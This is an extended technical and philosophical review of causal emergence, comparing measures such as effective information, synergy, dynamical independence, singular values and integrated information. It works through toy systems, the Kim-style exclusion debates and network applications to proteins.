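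I(X₁,X₂;Y) = redundant + unique to X₁ + unique to X₂ + synergistic

Either source alone provides the redundant information, while each unique amount comes from only one source. *Synergy* is information that parts carry jointly and no part carries alone. In *Greater than the parts*, Mediano, Rosas and colleagues (2022) compare synergy to stereoscopic depth, which takes both eyes to see, whereas either eye can see an object's colour.

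In this account, a feature that supervenes on the system's present state, such as parity, is causally emergent if it provides information about the system's future that no single part provides. Rosas and colleagues prove that a system has an emergent feature if and only if its parts together provide some synergistic information about its future, so an analyst can establish emergence without first proposing a feature. In larger systems, the analyst can use a stricter criterion and require information that no group of *k* parts provides.

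Either light alone gives no information about the next state, but the two together give 1 bit, so the whole bit is synergy. EI is also 1 bit at both levels. The two accounts therefore give the same amount of information but define emergence differently. *Partial Effective Information Decomposition for Synergistic Causality* (Yang, Wang and Zhang, 2026) connects them by describing coarse-graining as absorbing synergy into coarse variables. After the grouping, a single variable carries the bit that two variables previously carried jointly.

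Rosas and colleagues distinguish two forms of emergence. In *causal decoupling*, a collective feature predicts its own future or that of other collective features. The lights are an example because whether they match now determines whether they will match next but doesn't help predict either light. In *downward causation*, a collective feature predicts an individual part. This would happen if the lights were rewired so that the first came on if the two had differed and went off if they had matched, while a coin toss set the second. The two lights together would then determine the first light's next state, although neither alone would predict anything.

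The definition of "downward causation" is less radical than the name suggests. Parity, meaning whether the lights match, predicts better than each light does alone, but it adds nothing for someone who already knows the state of each light.

This account and Hoel's also give different results for the rewired lights. The lights have 1 bit of synergy, so they are emergent for Rosas and colleagues. They are not emergent on Hoel's account, because the full model has an EI of 1 bit and a CP of 1/2, and the other 14 groupings all score lower on both. After the rewiring, parity matters only as a cause, whereas Hoel's method uses the same grouping for causes and effects.

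### A test that can miss emergence

Calculating synergy directly takes a great deal of data, because the number of terms in the decomposition explodes as parts are added. Rosas and colleagues therefore offer a cheaper test of a proposed feature V. If Xⱼ is the present state of part *j* and V′ is the feature's future value, then

Ψ = I(V;V′) − Σⱼ I(Xⱼ;V′).

A positive Ψ establishes emergence. For the original lights, parity gives Ψ = 1 − 0 − 0 = 1 bit. Rosas and colleagues simulated collisions between small moving patterns in the Game of Life, took V to be the types of pattern on the grid, and found that Ψ was 0.58. V had almost no information about any single cell, which suggests that the patterns are decoupled from the cells as well as emergent.

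As *Emergence and Causality in Complex Systems* points out, the analyst has to supply V, and the test is only a sufficient condition, so a negative result is inconclusive. Rosas and colleagues got a negative result in a simulation of ten birds, with the flock's centre of mass as the proposed feature. When the birds did not avoid each other, they circled so regularly that the centre was highly predictable. But each bird's position also helped predict the centre, and because Ψ subtracts that shared information once for every bird, it came out negative.

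An invented system shows how large the error can be. Each of ten parts holds two bits. The first bit is the same in every part and never changes. The second changes at random, except that the parity of the ten second bits stays the same. A feature made up of the common bit and the parity predicts 2 bits of its own future. Each part alone predicts 1 bit of that future, the common bit, so Ψ is 2 − 10 = −8, although the parity is as emergent as it was with two lights.

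Sas, Rosas and colleagues (2026), in *Improved estimators of causal emergence for large systems*, add back the information that Ψ subtracts too many times. For *n* parts, their first correction is *n* − 1 times the information that all the parts share. In this example, the correction is 9 bits, which raises the result from −8 to the correct value of 1. Later corrections account for information shared by smaller groups and require increasing amounts of computation. Applying all the corrections gives the synergy itself. Sas and colleagues report that the new measures detect emergence in simulated and real flocking data.

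The corrected versions require the analyst to choose a definition of redundancy, whereas Ψ works with any definition that meets a few basic conditions. In their case studies, Sas and colleagues define redundancy as the smallest amount of information that any one part has about the target. With this definition, the corrected test can find synergy between parts that don't interact. For example, two unconnected switches that never change have 2 bits of information about their joint future, 1 bit each. The smallest amount is 1 bit, so the definition treats 1 bit as shared, and the test then finds 1 bit of synergy. Sas and colleagues reply in general terms that different definitions tend to give qualitatively similar results in practice, and that theirs behaves well in Gaussian systems, where the variables follow bell curves.

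Yang and colleagues try to avoid the choice by setting every part at random, independently of the others. They argue that independent parts have no redundancy, so synergy is the EI of the whole minus the EIs of the parts. This gives 0 for the switches and 1 bit for the lights, as it should. But if the machine flips the lights only one time in four, the formula gives 0.81 bits of synergy about the lights' full next state and 1 bit about whether they will match, which is only one fact about that state. Rosas and colleagues assume in their theory that synergy can't rise when the target loses detail, but here it does. Treating independent parts as free of redundancy is therefore also a choice of definition, and it conflicts with the theory it is meant to simplify.

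### Which parts?

Someone could also describe the lights by whether they match (their parity) and whether the first is on. The system still has the same four states and transition matrix, but parity is now one of the parts. Its present value alone predicts its future value, so no synergy remains and nothing is emergent.

Mediano and colleagues make this point with a single logic gate. They consider the dependence a strength, because a theory about wholes and parts should give different answers when the parts change. That is fair when the parts are as obvious as two lights, but the party lamp has no parts, so the account doesn't apply to it until someone invents some. The decomposition can identify a privileged level only if something else has already singled out the parts, whereas EI and CP need only the states, their transitions and a list of permitted groupings.

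### Watching the lights or setting them

In *Causal Emergence 2.0*, Hoel repeats his objection that observed frequencies can hide causes. He applies it to two rival approaches, information decomposition and dynamical independence, because both rely on mutual information in observed data. The example of the lights supports him. If the lights match at the start, they always match, so this feature never varies within a single run and Ψ is 0. The 1 bit appears only in data from runs that start in different states.

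Mediano and colleagues answer that their formulas apply to any joint distribution of present and future states, so an analyst who builds that distribution from interventions can read the results causally. They add that observation and intervention give the same results when researchers have measured every relevant variable. Measuring every relevant variable isn't quite enough in the example of the lights, where an observer can record both lights perfectly for a year and never find out what happens when they differ.

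Much like Eberhardt and Lee, Rosas and colleagues object that Hoel's equal shares can give weight to transitions the system never makes. The disagreement is therefore again about which intervention distribution to use. Hoel's objection counts against applying the decomposition to passive data, but not against the decomposition itself.

### Levels that run by themselves

The idea behind *dynamical independence* is that an emergent process should have laws of its own. Barnett and Seth (2021), in *Dynamical independence*, measure how far a coarse process falls short of this. If V is the coarse process's history, X the detailed history and V′ the coarse future, the process is independent when

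I(V′;X | V) = 0.

Someone who already knows the coarse history can't improve their forecast by learning the details. Barnett and Seth emphasise searching data for processes with this property, so the analyst needs to start with only a class of coarse variables, not a specific candidate. They show how to calculate the measure explicitly for linear systems.

Parity passes, because knowing the exact state of the lights doesn't improve the forecast that they will go on matching. Grouping the states into "both on" and "anything else" fails, because "anything else" includes states that lead to different forecasts. If both lights are off, both could be on next, but if only one is on, that can't happen. With all four states equally likely at the start, knowing the exact state improves the first forecast by 0.24 bits on average.

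But a process can also be independent of the details simply because nothing predicts it. "The first light is on" passes for this reason, since its next value is a coin toss. Altogether, 7 of the 15 groupings pass, including the full description and the one that merges everything.

Rosas, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *Software in the natural world*, develop a similar idea by analogy with computer programs. When a script runs the command c = a + b, the value of c depends on the values of a and b, and not on the electrons in the transistors. They propose that any system with a coarse level that is self-contained in this way is running software, whether or not anyone designed it. They define three kinds of self-containment:

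- *Informational closure* means that the details don't improve predictions of the coarse level, which is essentially Barnett and Seth's condition.
- *Causal closure* means that someone can control the coarse level without knowing the details.
- *Computational closure* means that a model of how the coarse level processes information can be built by grouping the states of the corresponding model one level down.

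According to *Emergence* (2025), a survey of the concept across the sciences, the informational and causal versions are equivalent, and both are stricter than the computational one.

To test causal closure, Rosas and colleagues first group coarse histories that lead to the same forecast of the coarse future. The result is called an *ε-machine*. They then group detailed histories by the same standard. The coarse level is closed if the second grouping needs no distinctions beyond those in the first. For parity, both groupings give two classes, one for matching lights and one for differing lights.

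Rosas and colleagues also argue that closed levels are useful in practice because they let an organism or an engineer control a system with feasible interventions. Anyone can heat a glass of water, but changing the momentum of one chosen molecule is almost impossible. This is a good reason to use a closed level, although it depends on which interventions the user can carry out.

Closure isn't meant to single out one level. *Software in the natural world* describes a lattice of levels, each a coarser version of those below it. Hoel criticises both closure and consistency for showing only that a level is a valid summary.

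The ε-machine can select a level, however, if the analyst builds it for the full system instead of for a proposed feature. It then gives the coarsest sorting of histories that keeps all predictive power. The resulting groups are "matching" and "differing" for the lights, and "lit" and "dark" for the party lamp. The analyst doesn't have to propose candidate levels or maximise a score. But a small change in the probabilities can change the result. If the machine flips the lights 49 times in 100 instead of 50, "both on" and "both off" no longer have the same future, and the ε-machine goes back to four states.

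### Running a system backwards

If each state leads with certainty to a next state that no other state leads to, the next state determines the present one. Zhang, Tao and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamical Reversibility and A New Theory of Causal Emergence based on SVD*, measure how close a system comes to this ideal without grouping any states. They use the *n* *singular values* of the transition matrix, which describe how strongly the matrix preserves differences in *n* independent directions. A singular value of 0 means that one step erases every difference in that direction.

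Let Γ be the sum of the singular values and *r* the number that are not 0. Zhang and colleagues say that "clear" causal emergence occurs when *r* is smaller than *n*, and they define its degree as

Γ × (1/r − 1/n).

The degree of emergence is the average of the nonzero singular values minus the average of all of them. The lights have singular values of 1, 1, 0 and 0, so their sum, Γ, is 2 and the degree of emergence is 2 × (1/2 − 1/4), or 0.5.

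Zhang and colleagues claim that their framework is equivalent to maximising EI. They prove that EI and the logarithm of Γ have the same maximum and minimum values, find a strong correlation between the two in simulations, and reach the same conclusions as Hoel on networks from his papers. The lights are a counterexample, because their degree of emergence is 0.5 but they show no gain in EI. The party lamp has the same singular values (1, 1, 0 and 0) and so the same degree of emergence, but its EI rises by 0.19 bits. Zhang and colleagues' measure behaves more like CP, which also divides by a quantity that grows with the number of states.

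The degree also does not equal the improvement that a coarse model would bring. In the ring of six perfect AND gates, 8 of the 64 singular values are nonzero, one for each state of the best coarse model. Γ is 20.39, which gives a degree of 2.23. But the average singular value of a transition matrix cannot exceed 1, and it rises from 0.32 in the full model to 1 in the coarse one, a gain of only 0.68.

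There may be no suitable coarse model. Suppose a game has three squares. A player on square 1 or 2 stays there, and a player on square 3 moves to 1 or 2 at random. The third row of the matrix is the average of the other two, which makes one singular value 0 and the degree 0.37. Yet no two squares lead to the same results. No coarse model has a higher EI than the full one, and no consistent one has a higher CP. Zhang and colleagues count sensitivity to such relations between rows as an advantage, because EI can't detect them. This sensitivity helps find redundancy in a matrix, but the redundancy doesn't always correspond to a level.

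In practice, matrices rarely have singular values of exactly 0, so Zhang and colleagues also define "vague" emergence, which ignores values below a threshold. When the machine flips the lights one time in four, the singular values are 1, 1, 0.5 and 0.5. A threshold of 0.1 gives a degree of emergence of 0, and a threshold of 0.6 gives 0.25. They recommend choosing the threshold by looking for a clear drop in the list of values, which only works if the list has one.

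Hoel criticises the same instability and suggests a fix. He drops the largest singular value, which is at least 1 for every transition matrix, and subtracts the average of the remaining values from the largest of them. This measure needs no threshold. It gives 0.67 for the lights with a fair coin and 0.33 when they flip one time in four.

Zhang and colleagues have a separate method for finding a level, which clusters states whose rows are similar in the directions with the largest singular values. The analyst's choice of threshold fixes the number of clusters, and therefore how coarse the level is. Zhang and colleagues concede that their score, which doesn't group states, doesn't capture the idea that a whole is greater than the sum of its parts.

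### A single grain

Integrated information theory, Tononi's theory of consciousness, has the strictest rule for choosing a level. Its central quantity, Φ, measures how much of a system's power over its own past and future states would be lost if the system were cut in two at its weakest point. An analyst supplies the elements, their present state, the transition probabilities and the permitted *grains*, meaning scales in space and time, then compares Φ across sets of elements and grains. The theory selects the set and grain with the highest Φ and holds that nothing overlapping with them is conscious. *Causal Emergence 2.0* describes this exclusion rule as perhaps the theory's most controversial assumption.

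In its standard form, the theory requires each element's next value to be independent of the others' next values once the present state is known. It therefore doesn't apply to the two lights alone, because they flip together. The modeller can fix this by adding the coin as a third element. Each light then depends only on itself and the coin, and the coin depends on nothing. The lights don't influence each other, and Φ is 0 for every group of two or three elements at the detailed level. The parity survives because the coin is a common cause of both lights' behaviour.

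Adding the coin also breaks the tie in EI, in favor of the detailed description. The three-element model has an EI of 2 bits, because anyone who knows the coin can predict both lights, while the parity model still has 1 bit.

The rewired lights meet the independence requirement without a coin. The second light affects the first, but nothing affects the second, and the theory requires influence in both directions. Φ for the pair is therefore 0, although Rosas and colleagues would find one bit of downward causation.

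### Selecting, approving and scoring

Some of these measures select a level from a set of alternatives, some test whether a level that the analyst proposes qualifies, and others score a whole system without identifying a level. The table gives their results for the two lights with a fair coin, and for the lights when the machine flips them one time in four.

| Measure | Job | Flipped half the time | Flipped a quarter of the time |
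|---|---|---|---|
| EI | Selects | Tie at 1 bit | Full description, 1.19 bits to 1 |
| CP | Selects | Parity, 1 to 0.50 | Parity, 1 to 0.59 |
| ε-machine of the full system | Selects | Parity | Full description |
| Integrated information | Selects | Needs the coin as an element | Needs the coin as an element |
| Closure, dynamical independence | Approves | Parity passes | Parity passes |
| Ψ | Approves | Parity passes, 1 bit | Parity passes, 1 bit |
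| Synergy | Scores | 1 bit | 0.81 or 1 bit, depending on the definition |
| Singular values | Scores | 0.5 | 0 or 0.25, depending on the threshold |

With a fair coin, the parity model retains all the information that the full description contains, and every measure that applies is at least compatible with it. This is limited support for parity, because the full description also satisfies closure, and neither synergy nor the singular values involve parity.

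When the machine flips the lights a quarter of the time, the full description has 0.19 bits of information that the parity model lacks, about which of the two matching states or which of the two differing states comes next. The ε-machine keeps any information that helps prediction, so it selects the full description, as EI does. CP selects parity because it trades those bits for a smaller model. Parity is as closed and synergistic as before, but neither property determines whether the description should include the extra 0.19 bits.

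Liu and Zhang reach a similar conclusion more abstractly. They treat emergence as an improvement in a chosen property under a chosen coarse-graining. An analyst can make the result depend less on the choice of coarse-graining by searching for the best one, but "best" is still defined by the chosen property, and more than one coarse-graining may be best.

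## Is the gain in the world or only in our models?

Hoel presents causal emergence partly as an answer to an old philosophical worry that large-scale things never really cause anything. Jaegwon Kim gave the worry its best-known form in an argument against philosophers who hold that the mind depends on the brain but is not the same thing. If he is right, their view implies that pain never makes anyone call a doctor, and only the brain state underlying the pain does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mental Causation* says this matters because people whose decisions caused none of their behaviour would seem little more than passive observers of it.

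### Kim's exclusion argument

Baltimore (2013), in *Type Physicalism and Causal Exclusion*, sets the argument out in ten steps. Slightly shortened, and with pain as the example, it runs:

1. Suppose that pain causes a wish to see a doctor.
2. The wish depends on a brain state, which guarantees that the wish occurs.
3. The pain can therefore cause the wish only by causing that brain state.
4. The pain also depends on a brain state, an earlier one, which guarantees the pain.
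5. If the pain causes the later brain state, the earlier brain state causes it too.
6. The pain and the earlier brain state are not the same thing.
7. The later brain state therefore has two distinct causes, each of them sufficient.
8. No event has two sufficient causes at once, except in special cases such as two bullets that reach a victim's heart together.

The pain and the brain state can't both be the cause. Physicalists usually hold that every physical event has a physical cause, so they have to keep the brain state, which leaves the pain with no causal role.

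The argument depends heavily on step 3. Kim (1999) defends it in *Making Sense of Emergence* with the example of a sculptor, who can make a block of marble beautiful only by giving it the right shape, colour and texture. He accepts that large objects have causal powers. A vase that weighs a kilogram can do things that none of its parts can, since no part weighs a kilogram. But emergence in the traditional sense requires powers beyond those of the parts and their arrangement.

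Some critics objected that if the argument works against pain, it should also work against cells and storms, leaving causation only in fundamental physics. Kim replied that his argument concerns two properties of one object, whereas the levels of science describe different objects, such as a brain and its atoms. Baltimore answers that properties of different objects can also compete as explanations. In an example from the philosopher Thomas Bontly, a driver's drunkenness and an icy road compete to explain a crash. Even Kim's narrower version applies to the party lamp, because "red" and "lit" describe the same lamp at the same moment.

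### Hoel's reversal

The exclusion argument allows only one cause, and physicalists assume by default that it is the detailed state. Hoel, Albantakis and Tononi proposed using a measurement to decide. If the coarse model has the higher EI, they treat the coarse state as the cause and the detailed state as causally idle. Their 2013 paper, *Quantifying causal emergence shows that macro can beat micro*, calls this "supersedence". *Can the macro beat the micro?* (2016) makes the same argument with integrated information and calls it "micro causal exclusion".

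The reversal doesn't address Kim's premises. His argument concerns the causes of a particular event, whereas EI is an average over experiments on a whole system. Suppose the lamp is red now and still lit a second later. Being red was sufficient for it to be lit a second later, and so was being lit. The two-state model has a higher average (1 bit, compared with 0.81 bits for the four-state model), but that doesn't make red any less sufficient on this occasion.

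Kim's defenders can reply that noise doesn't help Hoel, because the argument can be restated in terms of chances. Nothing about the lamp is sufficient for its next colour to be green, but its detailed state fixes the chance of everything that can happen next, so the coarse state adds nothing.

Hoel has since moved away from reversing Kim's principle. In replies to readers of his essay on agency, he described supersedence and an alternative, "layering", in which the macroscale adds its contribution to that of the microscale. He said he had argued for supersedence in 2013 and for layering in his paper on maps and territories. The 2026 theory also lets the microscale keep its share. It no longer reverses Kim's principle, because it allows causes at several levels to operate at once.

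### Explanations or powers?

Dewhurst (2020), in *Causal Emergence and Real Patterns*, accepts that a coarse model can be more informative but disputes how to interpret the gain. EI relies on an *interventionist* account of causation, which the philosopher James Woodward developed in detail. Roughly, X causes Y if some possible intervention on X would change Y. Woodward is mainly interested in how causal claims work in science, and much less in what causation ultimately is. Dewhurst concludes that a rise in EI is evidence of better causal explanations, not of new causal powers.

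*Ontological* emergence adds new properties or powers to the world, while *epistemic* emergence gives an investigator a better way to explain or predict what was already there. When a modeller groups the lamp's colours, only the description changes, so Dewhurst considers the gain epistemic. He finds support for both readings in Hoel, who compares a map with a territory, which suggests a better description, but also writes of the "power" of causal relationships at the macroscale, which suggests ontological emergence.

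Dewhurst leaves Hoel one possible defense. If causation is nothing more than the patterns that interventionists describe, there is no deeper kind of causal power for the coarse model to lack, and a gain in EI could count as emergence in a weak ontological sense. Dewhurst takes no side on whether causation is like this, but warns that this weak emergence won't satisfy anyone who hoped for new causal powers.

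### Can anyone set a lamp to "lit"?

If Hoel does mean powers, Dewhurst sees another problem, which philosophers call *fat-handedness*. An intervention is fat-handed if it changes something besides its target that could also produce the effect. For example, a doctor who injects a drug also pricks the patient, and the prick alone might raise their pulse. All interventions on coarse variables seem to have this fault. Nobody can set the lamp to "lit" without making it red, green or blue, and any of those colours is enough to keep it lit.

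Dewhurst adds that if EI measured a rise in causal power at the coarse level, some matching change should appear at the detailed level, which has undergone the same intervention. The lamp example supports his point, since the detailed model also has an EI of 1 bit when the inputs match.

Woodward has given the main reply to the charge of fat-handedness. The rule against fat-handed interventions is meant to exclude confounders, which are other causes that happen to change along with the one being tested. The doctor can separate the effect of the needle from that of the drug by injecting some patients with salt water. But no experiment could change whether the lamp is lit without changing its detailed state. In a 2015 paper on exclusion, Woodward therefore exempts the states that realise a coarse variable from the rule. Without this exemption, every coarse variable would fail the test, so the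 test couldn't distinguish coarse causes from coarse variables that are merely correlated with the effect.

The philosopher Michael Baumgartner objects that the exemption makes the matter impossible to settle by experiment. If "lit" had no effect and the colours alone were the cause, every permitted experiment would have the same result as if "lit" did have an effect. The objection is fair, but it applies equally to a reductionist who claims to know that "lit" has no effect. *Exclusion Excluded* describes a "robust debate" over whether interventionists are entitled to reject Kim's principle.

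A parallel dispute concerns experiments in neuroscience. To show that a part belongs to a mechanism, researchers change the part and watch the whole, then change the whole and watch the part. Critics found this incoherent because the whole's behaviour isn't separate from that of its parts. A 2021 revision avoids the problem by treating the mechanism as a sequence in time, from an input through the part to an output. Şerban (2026), in *Rethinking interlevel experiments*, argues that the revision works only because it gives up the separate part–whole relation it was meant to explain. On this reading, experiments on nerve impulses find intermediate causes and reveal causal structure at several scales, but they don't reveal a special relation between levels.

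Woodward's reply allows both "red" and "lit" to be causes. This protects coarse causes from Kim's argument, but it also undermines Hoel's 2013 reversal, which depends on the two competing. *Emergence in Ontic Structural Realism* (Dvořák, 2023) sets out Jessica Wilson's account of how they can avoid competing. Wilson holds that a weakly emergent feature has some of the causal powers of the state that realises it, and no others. A red lamp can stay lit and can also shine on black-and-white photographic paper without spoiling it. "Lit" has only the power to stay lit. When the lamp stays lit, it exercises a single power that belongs to both "red" and "lit". Wilson therefore counts "lit" as a distinct feature because it has fewer powers than "red", which is awkward for anyone who reads a higher EI as more power.

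### Gliders and other real patterns

Dewhurst thinks Hoel's theory makes most sense as an account of what Daniel Dennett called *real patterns*. Dennett's main example, from 1991, is the Game of Life. At each step, a live cell survives if two or three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a dead cell comes alive if exactly three are. A glider is a pattern of five live cells that changes shape and reappears one cell further along a diagonal every four steps. Someone who recognises gliders can predict much of what a grid will do without calculating every cell, although a collision may make the prediction wrong. Dennett counts a pattern as real if some description that uses it is shorter than a *bit map*, which lists the state of every cell.

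Describing a pattern by its objects can take far fewer bits than describing every cell. A bit map of a 100 by 100 grid takes 10,000 bits. If the grid's opposite edges join and it is empty except for one glider, the glider has 10,000 possible positions and 16 combinations of direction and shape, so 18 bits are enough for anyone who already knows what a glider is.

James Ladyman and Don Ross turned the idea into two conditions in a 2007 book, which Dewhurst quotes. In plainer words, a pattern is real if and only if:

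1. From some physically possible point of view, an observer could use it to predict cases beyond those already observed.
2. It encodes the events more efficiently than a bit map does, and from at least one such point of view there is some aspect of the events that nobody could track without it.

These conditions can make a level objective without making it the only one. Whether 18 bits are enough to describe a glider doesn't depend on anyone's taste, but several patterns can qualify on the same grid. Dennett points out that gliders can serve as the signals in a working computer, so someone could also describe the cells as a machine playing chess. Holly Andersen, another philosopher whom Dewhurst cites, holds that patterns are objective even though people with different goals will pick out different ones.

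Some philosophers doubt that such patterns exist in their own right. Dvořák reports Paul Humphreys's view that only the individual birds exist, not the flock. Dvořák reads Ladyman as taking a middle position, that higher-level things are real patterns but exist only relative to a suitable standpoint for knowing about them.

Dewhurst suggests that EI provides something like a formal method for finding the best pattern. Dennett's own example of a pattern, the glider, is a problem for this proposal. Suppose the modeller leaves out every arrangement of the grid except a single glider, as Hoel's 2017 paper allows. The model then has 160,000 states, each leading to a different next state, and an EI of 17.3 bits. The full grid has an EI of more than 900 bits, because random settings of its cells lead to a vast range of next states. Choosing by EI would therefore favour the bit map over the glider.

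In new calculations, the glider model has a higher CP (1) than the full grid (at most 0.85). Dewhurst may in effect have had this measure in mind, because the figure he gives as the EI of Hoel's eight-state chain, 0.18, is really its CP. But CP doesn't measure how good a pattern is either, since a model that includes only two unchanging arrangements also scores 1, however little it helps predict the rest of the grid.

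### How much detail does a cause need?

Yablo's rule of *proportionality* offers another way to choose a level. In his 1992 example, a pigeon that has learned to peck at red things pecks at a scarlet triangle. "Scarlet" is too specific a cause, since the pigeon would also have pecked at a crimson one, and "coloured" is too general, since it would have ignored a blue one. "Red" has as much detail as the effect requires and no more. Yablo used the rule against Kim, arguing that pain can be a better candidate for the cause of someone's behaviour than the exact brain state that realises it.

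Woodward restated proportionality in terms of variables. In his version, a good causal description gives the conditions under which each alternative effect would occur and omits distinctions that make no difference to the effect.

Eberhardt and Lee's penalty kick shows how this differs from maximising a score. Suppose a player aims at one of eight spots, four on each side of the goal. The ball lands on the chosen spot half the time, and otherwise on one of the other three spots on that side, with equal chances. The proportional cause depends on the effect:

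- If the effect is the side where the ball lands, the cause is the side the player aimed at.
- If the effect is the exact spot, the cause is the exact aim.

In both cases, choosing by EI gives the eight-spot description (1.21 bits to 1), and choosing by CP gives "left or right" (1 to 0.40). Neither score depends on the question.

Now suppose the player is so inaccurate that the ball is equally likely to land on any spot on the chosen side. The exact aim no longer affects anything, so the side becomes the proportional cause of both effects. This is close to Hoel's idea that noise can favour a coarse cause, but it involves no claim that the coarse description contains more information. (In this case the two descriptions tie at 1 bit.)

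In 2016 the philosopher Laura Franklin-Hall objected that Woodward's rule depends too much on which variables the modeller starts with. In the lamp example, a modeller could use a variable with only two values, red and dark. Switching between them always changes whether the lamp will be lit, so "red" satisfies the rule just as "lit" does. Requiring variables to cover every condition under which the effect would occur could fix this, but Franklin-Hall argues that interventionism would then recommend explanations so general that they are nearly empty. If a pigeon would also peck when a researcher stimulated its brain, the proportional cause of its pecking becomes "a red object, or a stimulated brain, or anything else that makes it peck".

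Part of this objection doesn't apply to EI. The transition matrix lists all the states, and a coarse-graining must put each one in a group, so a modeller can't compare red with dark and ignore green and blue. But the modeller still chooses which states to list. Suppose someone divides "dark" into three lasting faults: a broken bulb, a blown fuse and a cut wire. The detailed model now has six states and an EI of 1.79 bits. "Lit or dark" still has 1 bit, but a model with four states, "lit" and the three faults, has 2 bits. The highest-scoring level has changed even though the lamp is the same. CP doesn't prevent this, because both coarse models score 1 and Hoel breaks ties in favour of the model with more states.

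### When the lowest level has no noise

The modeller's list also affects how much noise there is to remove. A microscale that is deterministic and never merges states already has the highest possible EI, so no coarser model can have a higher EI.

Suppose the party lamp turns out not to be random. It contains a loop of ten colours, each red, green or blue. The lamp shows the colour at the front and moves the loop on by one place every second. There are 59,049 possible loops, plus the dark state. If an experimenter sets the visible colour and leaves the rest of the loop to chance, the next colour is equally likely to be red, green or blue, as in the original table.

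| Model of the lamp | States | EI (bits) | CP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole loop, or dark | 59,050 | 15.85 | 1 |
| Visible colour, or dark | 4 | 0.81 | 0.41 |
| Lit or dark | 2 | 1 | 1 |

An experimenter who can see only the colours finds causal emergence but would find none after opening the lamp. The gain from 0.81 bits to 1 is a real property of the four-state model, but it exists because that model leaves out the loop.

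Christian List and Marcus Pivato argued in 2015 that chance can be real at a higher level even when the level below is deterministic. Dewhurst describes this as roughly the opposite of causal emergence, since uncertainty appears at the higher level instead of disappearing. On their view, Hoel could say that the visible lamp really is random at its own level. The two-state model would then improve on a real level of description, though it would still have far less EI than the whole loop.

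Physicists have not settled whether the lowest level of the real world is like the loop. In standard quantum mechanics, an isolated system evolves deterministically and never merges states, but physicists disagree about whether measurement introduces genuine chance. Hoel left the matter open in 2017, and in his 2026 paper he adds that chaotic systems can amplify even tiny amounts of real randomness. He also argues that if all uncertainty came from ignorance, only a closed model of the entire universe could be free of it. Nobody could intervene on such a model from outside, so it would contain no causation. Most of the causal models scientists use, however, leave things out and therefore contain noise or overlapping effects.

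This describes most scientific practice well. But a model doesn't have to cover the universe to be free of noise and overlap, as the lamp with the loop shows. An engineer could build such a lamp to run almost perfectly and still intervene on it by loading a new list of colours. For well-made machines, the amount of causal emergence may depend mostly on how much of the machine the modeller includes.

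Hoel's point about the universe also limits what we can prove with causal emergence. If the complete physical description contains no causes, a macroscale can outdo only another incomplete model, not fundamental physics. Ladyman and Ross hold a similar view. As Dvořák explains, they think that fundamental physics describes the structure of the whole universe and that causes appear only in the other sciences. This blocks Kim's argument, because there are no fundamental causes to exclude pain as a cause, but it also means we can't use causal emergence to show that pain surpasses such causes.

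## What have the measures found in brains and cells?

A modeller can write down the transition matrix for lamps and logic gates, but nobody can do this for a living cell or a brain. Even 20 genes that are each on or off have more than a million joint states, and measuring the matrix would mean setting the cell to each state many times. Researchers therefore either derive a matrix from a diagram of which parts interact or estimate probabilities from recordings of the system running by itself. Both methods limit what a score can show about causation.

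### A random walk on a diagram

In *Uncertainty and causal emergence in complex networks*, Klein and Hoel (2019) turn a network diagram into a transition matrix by imagining a walker who stands on one node and follows one of its outgoing links at random. If a node links to two others, its row contains 1/2 for each. If the links have weights, the walker follows heavier ones more often. They then compute the EI with the usual formula, counting each node as one state.

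This changes what a state is. In the 2013 paper, a state was a setting of all the elements at once, so four gates had 16 states. The walker's network has only four states, one for each gate, and its matrix records which gates are connected but not what they do. In the diagram of the four misfiring AND gates, each gate feeds the two gates of the other pair. The table compares the walker's EI with the EI of the gates' on/off states for three kinds of gate that could fit this diagram. For all three, the coarse model treats a pair as "on" when both its gates are on. All the values except the first row's 1.15 and 1.55 are new calculations.

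| Kind of gate | On/off states: four gates | On/off states: two pairs | Walker: four gates | Walker: two pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND, misfires 30% of the time | 1.15 | 1.55 | 1 | 1 |
| AND, perfect | 1.62 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Exclusive or, perfect | 2 | 0.92 | 1 | 1 |

Grouping raises the effective information (EI) of the AND gates and lowers that of the exclusive-or gates, but the walker's EI is the same every time because the diagram does not change.

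The walker also makes a node with many links look noisy. A gene that reliably switches on eight others gets 3 bits of uncertainty, because the walker can follow only one link at a time, while a gene whose single target responds one time in ten gets none. Klein and Hoel warn that EI can be interpreted validly only if the links represent actual dependencies, such as causal relationships. Even then, an unweighted diagram shows how widely each node's influence spreads but not how reliable that influence is.

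### Food webs and power grids

Klein and Hoel calculated effectiveness for 84 real networks of up to 40,000 nodes. Biological networks had the lowest average and technological ones, such as power grids and airline routes, the highest. The biological group includes metabolic networks, brain maps and food webs, whose links represent very different things.

To compare levels, they merged nearby nodes one at a time and kept each merger that raised EI, unless it changed where walkers would be after 500 steps. The largest networks were too big for this, so the comparison used connected samples of 50 to 200 nodes from the biological and technological networks. The biological samples gained more EI than the technological ones, and the difference grew with sample size. This does compare levels, but only within fragments of each network. The method also never undoes a merger, so a different starting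 node could lead to a different grouping.

Networks that Klein and Hoel grew by computer suggest where the gains come from. Gains appeared only when new nodes favoured well-connected ones so strongly that the network came to resemble a star. In a star with one hub and eight outer nodes, the EI is 0.50 bits, and merging the outer nodes raises it to 1 bit. But a walker left alone in the star spends half its time at the hub, and with those frequencies the detailed network also has 1 bit. The objection about matched inputs therefore applies to networks too. (The 0.50 bits and the matched comparison are new calculations.)

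### Proteins in 1,840 species

In *Evolution and emergence* (2021), Klein, Hoel and colleagues applied the same approach to protein networks from 1,539 bacteria, 111 archaea and 190 eukaryotes, the group that includes animals, plants and fungi. Each node is a protein, and a link generally means two proteins can bind. Average effectiveness was 0.77 in bacteria and 0.72 in eukaryotes. Grouping proteins raised EI more in eukaryotes, even after adjustment for network size.

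Klein and colleagues suggest that evolution favours this arrangement. Overlapping links between proteins protect a cell that loses one of them, while groups of proteins can still act reliably. As evidence, they removed proteins at random from each network and measured how well it held together. Grouped proteins had an average resilience of 0.54, compared with 0.33 for ungrouped ones. Some of this difference may come from the method, which groups proteins with similar links, and losing one of several similar proteins should do little damage to a network.

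The walker is equally likely to move from a protein to any of its binding partners. Klein and colleagues acknowledge that real binding depends on conditions such as how common each protein is, and that knowing the true probabilities could change their analysis. They also report that their results held when they gave the links different weights.

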